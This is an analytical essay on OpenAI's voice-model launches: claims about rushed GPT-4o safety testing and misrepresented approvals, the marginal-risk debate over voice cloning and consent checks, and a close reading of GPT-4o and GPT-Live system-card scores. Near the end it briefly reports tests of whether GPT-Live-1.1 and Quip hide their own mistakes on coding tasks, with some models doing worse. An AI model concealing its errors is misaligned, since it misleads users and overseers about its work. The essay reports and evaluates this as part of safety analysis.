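Saunders resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch, so he could not have watched the GPT‑4o tests. His statement is more useful as evidence of OpenAI's usual practice. The preparedness team's representative presented the compressed week of testing as something his colleagues had resolved not to repeat. If Saunders is right, OpenAI had already been rushing safety work to meet launch dates, and GPT‑4o was less of an exception than the representative's account suggests.

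Former employees may want to justify leaving, and current employees depend on the company for their pay. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter that asked AI companies to exempt workers from confidentiality agreements so they could warn the public about risks. While such agreements apply, the public will hear mostly from people who have left or who won't give their names. The lack of named current employees among the critics is therefore weak evidence of how many current employees agree with them.

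### Approvals from the safety board

Accounts of earlier models include the more serious charge that Altman falsely told colleagues that a safety body had approved something or that a model could skip its review. Such false claims could let a company meet its launch date by skipping a review instead of hurrying it.

OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had a joint safety committee that approved changes to GPT‑4. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. The story comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, an excerpt of which DeepLearning.AI summarises in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In another case, someone at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT‑4 in India without the safety board's approval.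 The blogger thezvi treats that story as confirmed in *OpenAI #16*, his commentary on a New Yorker investigation.

Hagey relied on insiders' accounts. Toner voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left the board when he returned, so she has a reason to defend her vote. Her version is at least specific enough to check, because the committee's records should show whether it approved three changes.

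Murati gave stronger evidence in May 2026, because she was under oath. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit to a profit-seeking company, and the court heard her recorded testimony. According to Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no".

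Murati now runs a rival AI company, and Musk, who brought the case, owns another. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she also testified she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023. Someone with a simple grudge would be unlikely to volunteer that. Shivon Zilis, a former director, told the same court that the board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the directors. She works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence needs more corroboration.

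Altman testified the following week. Musk's lawyer asked him whether he was completely trustworthy and cited directors' accusations of dishonesty. Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's corporate form, so the verdict doesn't show whether the jurors believed Murati about the safety board.

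### Whether OpenAI moved the launch to beat Google

The claim that competition set GPT‑4o's launch date comes mainly from a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT, which was running GPT‑4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT‑4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. It also alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported the family's claim that the new deadline "made proper safety testing impossible".

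OpenAI launched GPT‑4o on 13 May, a day before Google's event, and companies often try to upstage each other. But this doesn't show that OpenAI moved the launch to an earlier date. If it had always planned to launch in May and only picked the best day of the week for publicity, the testers would have lost very little time.

The lawsuit is weaker evidence for the one-week claim than it appears. Lawyers can put unproven claims in a complaint, and the Raines' lawyers attribute this one to "reports". They repeat the Post's anonymous quotations, as does the complaint that Tech Justice Law, a legal group, filed for another plaintiff in June 2026. All three accounts therefore rest on the Post's investigation. Both complaints also go further than the Post. They say that OpenAI compressed "months" of testing into a week, but the Post did not report that anyone had planned months of tests, that Altman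 had moved the date or that he had overruled anyone.

Gizmodo reported that Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, said he expects to show a jury that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release and that Sutskever quit over it. The claim about Sutskever sounds plausible because OpenAI announced his resignation the day after the launch, but he had been absent from the company since Altman's reinstatement in November 2023 and may well have decided to leave for other reasons. Evidence that the safety team objected would matter more, because it would show what people who knew the test results had advised.

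Even if Altman did move the date, more time for the rushed tests would probably not have helped Adam Raine. They covered cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, persuasion and the model's ability to act by itself. None measured how it would respond to a suicidal teenager over months of conversation. Longer red teaming might have exposed the danger if someone had thought to look for it. The family's lawyers separately argue that OpenAI relied on tests with single questions when it should have tested long conversations, a problem that could have remained however many weeks were added.

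OpenAI is contesting the lawsuits over ChatGPT, and their number is growing. In February 2026, the San Francisco court where the Raines had sued coordinated twelve cases against the company, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Basic questions remained open that May, including whether a chatbot counts as a product under liability law. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". In April, a federal judge considered whether a related suit duplicated a state case about the same events, and let it continue alongside that case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Tech Justice Law announced three more suits on 16 October.

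No court appears to have ruled on whether Altman moved the launch. The lawsuits could settle the question, because lawyers can demand internal documents and journalists can't. An OpenAI schedule from early 2024 that showed GPT‑4o launching in the autumn would make the family's claim much stronger. If the launch was already scheduled for May, the claim about Google would probably fail, but the testers would still have had only a week.

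## Why some say holding back achieves little

At least for voice cloning, sceptics doubt the insiders' assumption that a longer review, or a decision not to launch, would protect anyone. They argue that if a fraudster can buy an equally good tool elsewhere or download one for free, a company that withholds its own prevents little harm and denies everyone else a useful product. Social Media Today took roughly this view of xAI's voice cloning. It expected some misuse, but judged that deepfakes were bound to spread anyway and that the feature added no major new safety risks.

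### The harm that one release adds

The argument is about the harm that a release adds, which is the total harm if the company releases the product minus the total harm if it doesn't. Researchers call this marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) applies the term to models with open weights. A count of the frauds that people commit with the new product would overstate marginal risk, because some of those people would otherwise have committed fraud with another tool.

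An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters already pay $20 a month for a voice-cloning tool. Each makes 100 calls a month in a stolen voice and one call in 100 succeeds, so together they commit 1,000 frauds a month. A large company then launches its own cloning product, and 400 of the fraudsters switch to it. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above.

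| The new product (all numbers invented) | Monthly frauds using it | Monthly frauds in total | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the same and takes the same effort as the old tool | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Is free, so 200 more people take up fraud | 600 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Is twice as quick, so each of these 600 people makes 200 calls | 1,200 | 1,800 | 800 |
| Is part of an app with 300 million other users, and one in 100,000 of them tries ten calls | 1,500 | 2,100 | 1,100 |

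In the first row, criminals commit 400 frauds a month with the company's product, but withholding it would have prevented none of them. In the last row, withholding it would have prevented more than half of all the frauds, even though the old tool was on sale throughout. The sceptics' conclusion follows only if the new product resembles existing ones in price, ease of use and number of users.

A safeguard can also reduce the added harm. Suppose the product in the last row had a consent check that turned away nine in ten would-be fraudsters, who then went back to their old tool. Added frauds would fall from 1,100 a month to 110.

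If ten firms could each release a similar tool, each can correctly say that its own release would add almost no harm beyond that of the other nine, but the ten releases together may still do a great deal of harm. The argument is also weaker the earlier a firm releases, and it doesn't apply to the first firm at all.

### The people who go without

Withholding voice cloning deprives honest users of its benefits. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, a Hugging Face post, mentions people who could speak in their own voice again after losing it, and people learning new languages. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, encourages people who are losing their voices for medical reasons to make a copy in advance. A long delay is particularly hard on them because they may lose their speech before the product is released.

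Translators could also use voice models to keep a speaker recognisable in another language. Pierre Stock of the French AI company Mistral told VentureBeat that he could give its model ten seconds of his own French-accented speech and a German text, and it would speak the German in his voice and accent. Small developers benefit most from models they can download, since they don't have to negotiate a contract and can keep confidential recordings on their own computers.

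Sceptics who say that withholding a tool hurts honest users but doesn't inconvenience criminals have to believe that honest users depend more on a large company's product than criminals do. Otherwise, a patient could switch to the same rival tools as a criminal and would lose little. That is plausible for some users. A criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars will put up with an awkward program from an unknown website, whereas a speech therapist may need one that her hospital has approved. A small developer, however, can usually install whatever the criminal can.

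### What people can buy or download

Voice cloning was already easy to obtain when OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024. Start-ups sold it, and in late 2023 the German company Coqui had published XTTS‑v2, a free model that copied a voice from a six-second clip. Around the time of the preview, Nover, a reporter for GZERO Media, bought ElevenLabs' $22 plan and talked into a microphone for 12 minutes. About two hours later he had a copy of his voice, and he was amazed by how much it sounded like him. Voice Engine needed only 15 seconds of speech, but that was a small advantage for impersonating someone who had given a long interview.

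Large companies now sell voice cloning too. In September 2026 Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, which copies a voice from a 30-second sample. The voice's owner must also record their consent, and the system checks that the two recordings match (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*). Customers must own the sample or have the rights to it (Digital Trends, *New Gemini TTS can now replicate voices and act out scripts*). Google adds an inaudible watermark called SynthID to the audio. It also attaches a record of when the file was generated and whether anyone has modified it since (Deutscher, 2026, *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models*). Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* lists the model as generally available rather than as a preview.

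*Voxtral TTS* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mistral model that can clone a voice from as little as three seconds of audio. Native speakers who compared its cloned voices with those of an ElevenLabs model preferred Mistral's 68.4% of the time.

In October Mistral launched a successor, Voxtral 3. Mistral's *Voxtral 3* gives a figure of 30 minutes of audio for Pro Voice, a separate option for professional customers who find "basic voice cloning" inadequate. Basic cloning took three seconds of audio in the earlier model. The Belarusian technology site kv.by mistakenly reported the 30-minute figure as the requirement for cloning a voice with Voxtral 3, which would make the model far less useful to an impersonator.

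Mistral forbids customers to clone anyone's voice without explicit consent, but it has largely trusted them to obtain it. According to Mistral's *Voices*, a developer guide from before Voxtral 3, a customer had to supply only an audio file and a name for the new voice. Mistral was more cautious about downloads. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* explains that Mistral published the weights of Voxtral TTS for non-commercial use but limited them to fixed voices, and kept custom voices on its own platform. Even a company known for open models withheld the riskier function, much as OpenAI did when it sold only preset voices.

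Other developers have not held back their voice-cloning tools. Anyone can download Qwen3‑TTS, which the Chinese company Alibaba published in January 2026, and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Whoever runs the model can also remove any consent check. This is the best evidence for the sceptics, because an American company can't remove these files from people's computers by withholding its own tool.

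### How well consent checks work

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined six voice-cloning products in March 2025. Its testers tried to copy voices from publicly available recordings, as a scammer might. Four of the products, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayAI and Lovo, had no technical means of confirming that the speaker had agreed, according to BGR's *AI Voice Cloning Apps Should Terrify You*. Descript and Resemble AI made abuse harder, but the testers found ways around their protections. The test shows that a scammer could have used these products, but not how many did or whether the copies would have fooled anyone's relatives.

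At least one of the four companies has since tightened its rules. Speechify used to accept a form with a name and an email address as evidence of consent. In September 2026, it introduced a process that requires a spoken consent recording before a customer can create a voice, and it keeps the recording. Speechify has said it will switch off the old process but hasn't announced when, and voices already cloned will keep working.

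ElevenLabs is inconsistent about which kinds of voice cloning require a voice captcha, a test meant to confirm that the customer is the person speaking. In one explanation, it says that both its quick "instant" cloning and its slower "professional" cloning use one. In a comparison of the two, it lists only "consent confirmation" for the instant version, and *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* mentions the captcha requirement only for professional cloning. The instant version matters more for impersonation because it needs only a minute of someone's speech, which is much easier to find than the half hour needed for professional cloning. ElevenLabs also concedes that the captcha can't guarantee that a recording belongs to the customer, only that the customer was present and took part.

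| Product | Audio needed | Proof of consent |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, instant | About a minute | Customer's confirmation, possibly with a voice captcha |
| ElevenLabs, professional | 30 minutes to three hours | Voice captcha |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 30 seconds | Spoken consent that matches the sample |
| Mistral, Voxtral TTS on its own platform | Three seconds | Agreement to the usage policy |
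| Speechify | 10 to 30 seconds | Spoken consent |
| XTTS‑v2 and Qwen3‑TTS, downloaded | Six and three seconds | None that the developer can enforce |

A consent check is stronger if the speaker must read a different sentence each time. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes that a language model write a new sentence for every recording, so that nobody can reuse old audio. OpenAI's check uses a fixed sentence and lacks this protection. A forger who can fake even a new sentence already has a working copy of the voice, and gains from the stricter product only if it is better, cheaper or easier to use. An imperfect consent check can therefore keep a product's added harm low because less careful products exist.

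### VibeVoice after Microsoft withdrew it

Microsoft declined to release its speech model VALL‑E 2 in 2024, but the following year it published another, VibeVoice, for anyone to download. VibeVoice could copy voices from samples and produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers. According to the project's public page, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft released the model on 25 August and withdrew it on 5 September. The company had found people using the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but didn't explain what they had done.

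Microsoft first disabled the whole project and said it would stay disabled until the company was "confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Nobody could meet that condition for files that strangers had already copied. Microsoft later restored the page without the text-to-speech code. In May 2026 the page still linked to weights for one version of the model.

A group called vibevoice-community copied the *VibeVoice* code to preserve it and added unofficial tools for training the model further. Users also re-uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, where one copy was still online in August 2026, nearly a year after the withdrawal.

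The withdrawal may still have prevented some misuse. A newcomer now has to find a stranger's copy of the code and trust it, and some people won't bother. In the invented example, this extra effort would reduce the number of calls, but it would hardly affect a fraudster who had already downloaded the model or was willing to search for ten minutes.

The episode may have had more effect on Microsoft's next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, released in December 2025. Microsoft supplied its voices in a preprocessed form and asked users who wanted a custom voice to contact its team. The company said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to make the model start speaking sooner. This comes close to the standard for learning from a release, since Microsoft found misuse and later restricted the function that impersonators need. The same restriction would have protected more people if Microsoft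 had applied it in August, before anyone had a copy of the earlier model.

### What listeners and fraud figures show

Many listeners can't recognise a cloned voice. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues tested more than 500 people, who detected fake speech 73% of the time. The two studies used different voices and methods, so the later study's lower detection rate doesn't by itself show that the technology had improved.

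Neither experiment reproduces a fraudulent telephone call. The participants knew they were listening for fakes, while a grandmother who hears that her grandson is in jail has no such warning. A poor line may also hide a fake's flaws. But she knows his voice well and can ask the caller something only her grandson would know.

These results give the sceptics some support. The voices in both studies came from tools that existed by 2024. If those voices already deceived many people, a more realistic model has limited room to deceive more. Most of a new product's added harm would then have to come from a lower price, less effort or more users.

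Official fraud figures don't show how much harm one company's voice-cloning product added. The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of $2.95 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2024, but that total covers emails, text messages and ordinary calls as well as cloned voices, and it leaves out losses that victims never reported. Many victims can't tell whether they heard a clone or a human impostor, and hardly any could name the program that made the clone. Single cases show how large a loss can be but not how often such losses occur. According to BGR, for example, an employee in Hong Kong sent $25 million in 2024 to scammers who posed as the firm's finance chief.

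Sceptics could cite OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to BGR, he said at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025 that he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorise large transfers, because AI had "fully defeated" that kind of check. OpenAI had not yet widened access to its own voice-cloning tool, so if Altman was right, its restraint had not protected those institutions.

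### Why a very large product may be different

A company with hundreds of millions of users can do harm that a specialist supplier can't, even with the same technology. Professional criminals will seek out a cloning tool, but a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate, or a man angry with his former wife, may never think of cloning a voice until a button appears in an app he already uses. Consumer Reports' test can't measure this effect, because its testers had already decided to clone a voice.

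Large companies can also combine cloning with other functions. A fraudster with an ordinary text-to-speech tool has to write every reply while the victim waits. A full-duplex model such as GPT‑Live, if given a cloned voice, could carry on the conversation itself, so one person could run many calls at once. Such a model should therefore be compared with other products that can both copy a voice and hold a conversation. The gap between them is narrowing too, since Mistral sells Voxtral 3 with a kit for building agents that talk to callers by telephone and carry out tasks for them.

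A large firm's safeguards may spread to its competitors. ElevenLabs adopted Google's SynthID watermark in June 2026 (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*). A shared watermark is more useful than a private one because a bank or social network can check audio from several suppliers with the same method. But it won't catch a fraudster who uses a downloaded model that doesn't add a watermark.

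Spoken consent checks have also spread. OpenAI called for one in 2024, and xAI, Google and Speechify now use them. It's hard to say how much OpenAI's example contributed, because Consumer Reports had also publicly criticized Speechify, and any company that sells cloned voices has reason to fear lawsuits.

For a large company, the sceptics' argument is stronger against withholding voice cloning than against selling it with conditions. A consent check and a watermark delay most honest customers by no more than a few minutes. The main exception is people who have already lost their speech, because they can't read the consent sentence aloud. A company that wants to serve them would need to let someone else, such as a doctor, confirm their consent.

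## Do the reviews measure what goes wrong in use?

Developers saw the danger of voice cloning early enough to design consent checks for it. Other faults appear only after many people have talked to a product for weeks, and a release review will miss them if nobody has written a test for them. OpenAI has published detailed reviews of two voice models, GPT‑4o in August 2024 and GPT‑Live in July 2026. Both measure fairly well whether a model says something forbidden, but they reveal much less about emotional reliance and other harms that build up over many conversations.

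### How OpenAI tested GPT‑4o's speech

OpenAI's review started with outside red teamers, who tried to make the model misbehave. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. In the first of the four phases, they could ask only one question at a time. Later groups held longer conversations with versions that had some safeguards. The first three phases used an internal tool, and testers used the model much as a customer would only in the last phase, on the iPhone app.

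Red teaming finds faults but doesn't show how common they are. To measure this, OpenAI turned some of the testers' discoveries into repeatable tests and adapted many tests it already had for text. Voice Engine converted each written question to speech, and GPT‑4o responded to the recording with a spoken answer. A program then classified a transcript of the answer as safe or unsafe. This method let OpenAI reuse years of work on text and compare spoken answers directly with written ones.

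The table shows the main results. A score of 1.0 means that the model responded correctly every time.

| What the model should do | Comparison | GPT‑4o's speech at release |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid unsafe answers | 0.99 (same model, in text) | 1.0 |
| Answer harmless requests | 0.89 (same model, in text) | 0.91 |
| Refuse to identify a speaker by voice | 0.83 (early version) | 0.98 |
| Name the source of a famous quotation | 0.70 (early version) | 0.83 |
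| Handle questions about a speaker's traits | 0.60 (early version) | 0.84 |

The last row covers two kinds of question. The model should refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence, which a voice can't reveal, but it may say cautiously that someone sounds British. The released version still got about one in six of these questions wrong. OpenAI also checked whether a user's accent changed the model's behaviour. It used 27 voice samples from speakers in many countries and found no difference in safety, though all the samples were in English.

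OpenAI acknowledged limits to its method. TTS software reads some material badly, such as equations, so a wrong answer may result from how the software read the question. The recordings also lacked background noise, people talking over each other and much of real speakers' variation in tone.

OpenAI had anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and poor recordings weakened the model's safeguards. Interrupting the model while it spoke had a similar effect. The card gives no score for either problem. People use voice products in cars and kitchens, so tests with clean recordings probably overstated how well the safeguards would work.

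Scoring transcripts also meant ignoring every sound that isn't a word. OpenAI's filter for erotic and violent speech checked a transcript of the user's request and blocked the reply if the request was explicit. The company did not design the filter to catch moans, screams or gunshots, although it had some evidence that GPT‑4o refused to make sound effects.

### Catching the wrong voice

GPT‑4o occasionally imitated its user's voice. No set of written questions would have exposed this, because the words of the reply could be harmless. OpenAI linked some cases to very short, often inaudible messages from the user, which could occur when someone coughed or used the model hands-free in a noisy car.

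OpenAI therefore tested the sound itself. It measured two things about its classifier, the program that cuts GPT‑4o off when its voice departs from the preset one:

- Recall is the share of wrong voices that the classifier catches. It was 1.0 in English and in other languages, so the classifier missed none.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4% or 5% of the alarms were false.

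Perfect recall on a test doesn't guarantee perfect recall in use. For example, a classifier that catches all 300 wrong voices in a test could still miss as many as 1% of such voices in general. OpenAI doesn't say how many wrong voices it tested.

Precision is even harder to carry over from tests to real use, because it depends on how common wrong voices are. Suppose half of 2,000 test clips contain a wrong voice. A classifier with OpenAI's English scores would catch all 1,000 of those and wrongly stop about 42 of the others. If only one real conversation in 10,000 contains a wrong voice, the same classifier would correctly stop about 100 conversations in a million and wrongly stop about 42,000. OpenAI doesn't publish the mix of clips it used, so its real rate of false alarms may be far lower. It does acknowledge that its system cut off more non-English conversations than necessary.

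Even so, this is one of the most useful measurements in the two reviews, because OpenAI examined the audio directly and reported both kinds of error. The GPT‑Live card has no equivalent figures, only the red teamers' finding that the new models complied with company policy on voice cloning and impersonation without extra work.

### The persuasion study and its disappearance

GPT‑4o's medium rating for persuasion came from its text output. The model's articles and chatbot conversations were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons.

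OpenAI ran its separate study of speech in US states where forecasters expected one party to win the Senate race comfortably. Some participants listened to a recording voiced by GPT‑4o or a human, and others talked with the model or another person. OpenAI then measured how far their hypothetical party preferences shifted.

A conversation with GPT‑4o had 65% of the effect of a conversation with a person, and GPT‑4o's recordings had 78% of the effect of human ones. Within a week, the effect of talking to GPT‑4o fell from 5.7% to 0.8%, and the effect of talking to a person fell from 8.9% to 1.8%.

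These results support OpenAI's low rating for a single conversation. They are less informative about a political campaign, because a model with two-thirds of a human canvasser's effect can talk to far more people than a canvasser can. It can also talk to the same person every evening, and the study didn't test repeated conversations.

OpenAI's card for GPT‑Live contains no such study. The company had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework's categories in April 2025. In the post announcing that change, it said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

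Those measures can limit organised propaganda, which a company may be able to spot from an account's activity, but they don't show how persuasive a new voice is. GPT‑Live says "mhmm" and "yeah" while the user talks and stays quiet when they need time to think, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*. Good listeners do the same, and these habits might make the model more persuasive than GPT‑4o was. GPT‑Live's red teamers looked for scams and manipulation, but the card gives no score for either.

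### How OpenAI tested GPT‑Live

By 2026 OpenAI had nearly two years of experience with Advanced Voice Mode, which it used to write tests specifically for speech.

OpenAI built one set of tests from real conversations. It took recordings that users had agreed to share, removed personal details, transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and judged whether it was safe. It built each category around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally.

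For the other set, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its safety policies, including situations that few users had raised. It converted the requests to speech and played them to the models.

The two methods have different gaps. OpenAI's description suggests that, in the tests from real conversations, the model received a transcript instead of the recording. If so, those tests left out vocal signs that someone was crying or drunk. The synthetic tests did use audio, but the speech was machine-generated. The people who agree to share recordings may also differ from those who don't, since someone who confides in ChatGPT every night has more reason than most to refuse.

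The table gives the scores for the full-size models. Higher is safer.

| Category | Real prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Real prompts: GPT‑Live‑1 | Synthetic prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT‑Live‑1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
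| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

GPT‑Live‑1 mini, the model for free users, also improved on its predecessor in most categories. Its score on real prompts about illicit behaviour rose from 0.60 to 0.94. But its score on prompts about emotional reliance stayed at 0.78, so it failed on more than one in five of them.

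Advanced Voice Mode, which was already in wide use, scored between 0.57 and 0.90 on the synthetic prompts. In 2024 OpenAI had scored GPT‑4o's spoken answers at 1.0 for safety. The lower scores don't show that the product became more dangerous, because the tests were different. OpenAI converted the 2024 tests from general text tests, but it focused the synthetic prompts on areas where it expected its existing models to do badly. The 2024 results also didn't include scores for mental health or emotional reliance. The product had changed too, since OpenAI tested the latest version of Advanced Voice Mode.

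The contrast does show how little can be learned from the score of 1.0, since a model can pass every prompt and still have serious weaknesses the test doesn't cover. Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.57 on the synthetic mental health prompts, so it failed 43% of them, although they were much harder than ordinary conversation. OpenAI published this score on the day it launched the replacement, so customers learned of the weakness only when the company had a better product to offer.

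The way OpenAI chose the prompts also favours the new models. If an exam consists of questions that one student found difficult, a second student of equal ability will probably do better on it, because the questions were not chosen to expose her weaknesses. Some of GPT‑Live's improvement could have the same cause. This probably does not explain all of the improvement on illicit behaviour, because both models improved greatly on both kinds of prompt.

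For mental health and emotional reliance, GPT‑Live‑1 did much better than Advanced Voice Mode on the synthetic prompts but no better on the real ones. OpenAI's explanation is that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. Emotional reliance is usually harder to recognise from a few sentences than a request for help with a crime, because whether it is unhealthy for someone to say goodnight to ChatGPT depends on what the rest of their life is like.

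### One drop in a score

On real prompts, the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which means failures rose by half, from 12% to 18%. OpenAI calls this a slight regression and says it is not statistically significant.

A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance when the two models were really equally good. Whether a drop of six points meets that standard depends on the number of prompts, which the card doesn't give. If OpenAI used a separate random sample for each model, the number needed is approximately

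n = 1.96² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 0.06² ≈ 270 prompts per model.

Here, 1.96 comes from the 5% standard, the expression in brackets measures how much the two results vary by chance, and 0.06 is the difference between them. The result suggests that OpenAI used fewer than about 270 prompts in this category. The limit could be lower if it gave both models the same prompts, as it probably did. For example, about 130 prompts would have been enough for significance if the two models' results differed on 12% of them.

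With 200 separate prompts per model, the data would be compatible with anything from a fall of one percentage point in the failure rate to a rise of 13 points, so the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that nothing changed. OpenAI would have needed about 550 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 12% to 18%. A company that wants to know whether a new voice makes emotional reliance worse can collect that many, given how many people use the product.

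The drop may be due to chance. OpenAI compared two pairs of models in six categories of real prompts, and one or two of those twelve comparisons are likely to look bad by chance. But OpenAI chose prompts that exposed the old model's weaknesses, which should have helped GPT‑Live‑1, and the score still fell. The large gain on synthetic prompts doesn't settle whether the drop is real, because OpenAI warns that such gains may not carry over to real use.

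Even a rare problem could affect many people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of emotional dependence, The Decoder reported. HotHardware put the weekly users of ChatGPT's voice and dictation features at more than 150 million. If they resembled ChatGPT's users as a whole, about 225,000 would show such signs each week. This figure is rough because people who only dictate messages never hear a reply, and people who like talking to ChatGPT may be more prone to dependence than others. The failure rates of 12% and 18% don't apply directly to this group, since OpenAI chose unusually hard prompts.

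### The decline in GPT‑Live‑1.1

OpenAI lists a system card for a successor, GPT‑Live‑1.1, among its autumn 2026 publications. The model speaks more naturally and pronounces several languages better, according to kv.by. A smaller version, Quip, replaces GPT‑Live‑1 mini for free users.

The site reports that OpenAI found the new models about as safe as the old ones overall but worse on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. OpenAI said it would look into the causes and try to improve the results in future releases.

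kv.by doesn't report how large the declines were, whether they were statistically significant or why OpenAI launched the models anyway. The site has also misreported a figure for another voice product, Mistral's Voxtral 3, so its summary is fairly weak evidence. A fall from 0.97 to 0.96 for violence would hardly matter, whereas a fall from 0.82 to 0.70 for emotional reliance would be serious.

If OpenAI used the same test as in July, its main voice model has now become worse on emotional reliance twice in a row. If each change were a coin toss, this would happen a quarter of the time, so two declines in a row are weak evidence of a trend by themselves. But OpenAI is trying to make conversation more natural, and people may find a more natural companion harder to leave. That gives some reason to suspect a real trend, which a larger test could confirm or rule out.

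OpenAI also tested whether the new models hide their own mistakes. On programming tasks, GPT‑Live‑1.1 admitted a problem more often than its predecessor, while Quip did slightly worse than the model it replaced. Without internet access, Quip did better than its predecessor and the larger GPT‑Live‑1.1 did worse. kv.by adds that the tests left out protections included in the public versions, so users may see fewer failures than the tests found.

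If kv.by's account is right, a lower score on these tests doesn't by itself stop a launch. This is consistent with the July card, which sets no minimum score in any category. A company may reasonably accept a small drop in one area in exchange for a gain in another, but without a minimum, an outsider can't tell how large a drop it would accept.

### What happens during a call

Besides training the model to be safe, OpenAI checks what the user and GPT‑Live say during the conversation. If the system detects something unsafe, it can redirect the reply, interrupt it with a spoken safety message or show sources of help on the screen. In more dangerous cases it ends the call. In a conversation about self-harm, it can offer a crisis helpline, and HotHardware reports that parents who have linked their account to their child's may receive a notification.

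These checks suit speech better than a filter that waits for the whole answer. They could also stop the kinds of unsafe replies the model gave in tests, so fewer users may hear such replies than the scores suggest. But the card doesn't report how often the system catches an unsafe reply, how much of the reply the user hears first or how often it interrupts a harmless conversation. These interruptions matter for safety too, because someone who has finally said aloud that they want to die may take a sudden end to the call as a rejection.

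OpenAI's red teamers tested the models without these outside checks. They first tested a version with no safety training as a baseline, then did two more rounds as OpenAI added safeguards. Their work covered voices that sound like children and the distorted audio that had seemed to weaken GPT‑4o. Early findings led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI says later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust, but it doesn't give the number of testers or their results. The 2024 card gave more information about the testers but also left out most of their individual findings.

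OpenAI also tested GPT‑Live in a particular setup, letting it pass difficult questions to a text model because customers would use it that way. At launch, the text model was GPT‑5.5. If OpenAI changes that model, some of the scores may no longer apply. In September, OpenAI opened GPT‑Live‑1 to developers, who can pair it with other models and tools, so the July tests match their products less closely than they match a conversation in ChatGPT.

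OpenAI relied on the SynthID watermark to trace GPT‑Live audio after a call, but did not announce it until 31 July, 23 days after launch. It also let other companies build its checking tool into their own systems.

The lack of a watermark in the first weeks probably did limited harm, because users could choose only preset voices and so couldn't easily impersonate someone they knew. Recordings from those weeks may still circulate unmarked. The watermark was in place by September, when custom voices made impersonation a greater concern. It helps more with recordings than with live calls, since a person who answers the phone has no file to check.

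### Harm that builds up over time

In 2024, GPT‑4o scored 1.0 on a test of whether it would give instructions for self-harm. The test was worth running, but a chatbot can harm a suicidal person without giving instructions, for example by agreeing over several weeks that nobody else understands them.

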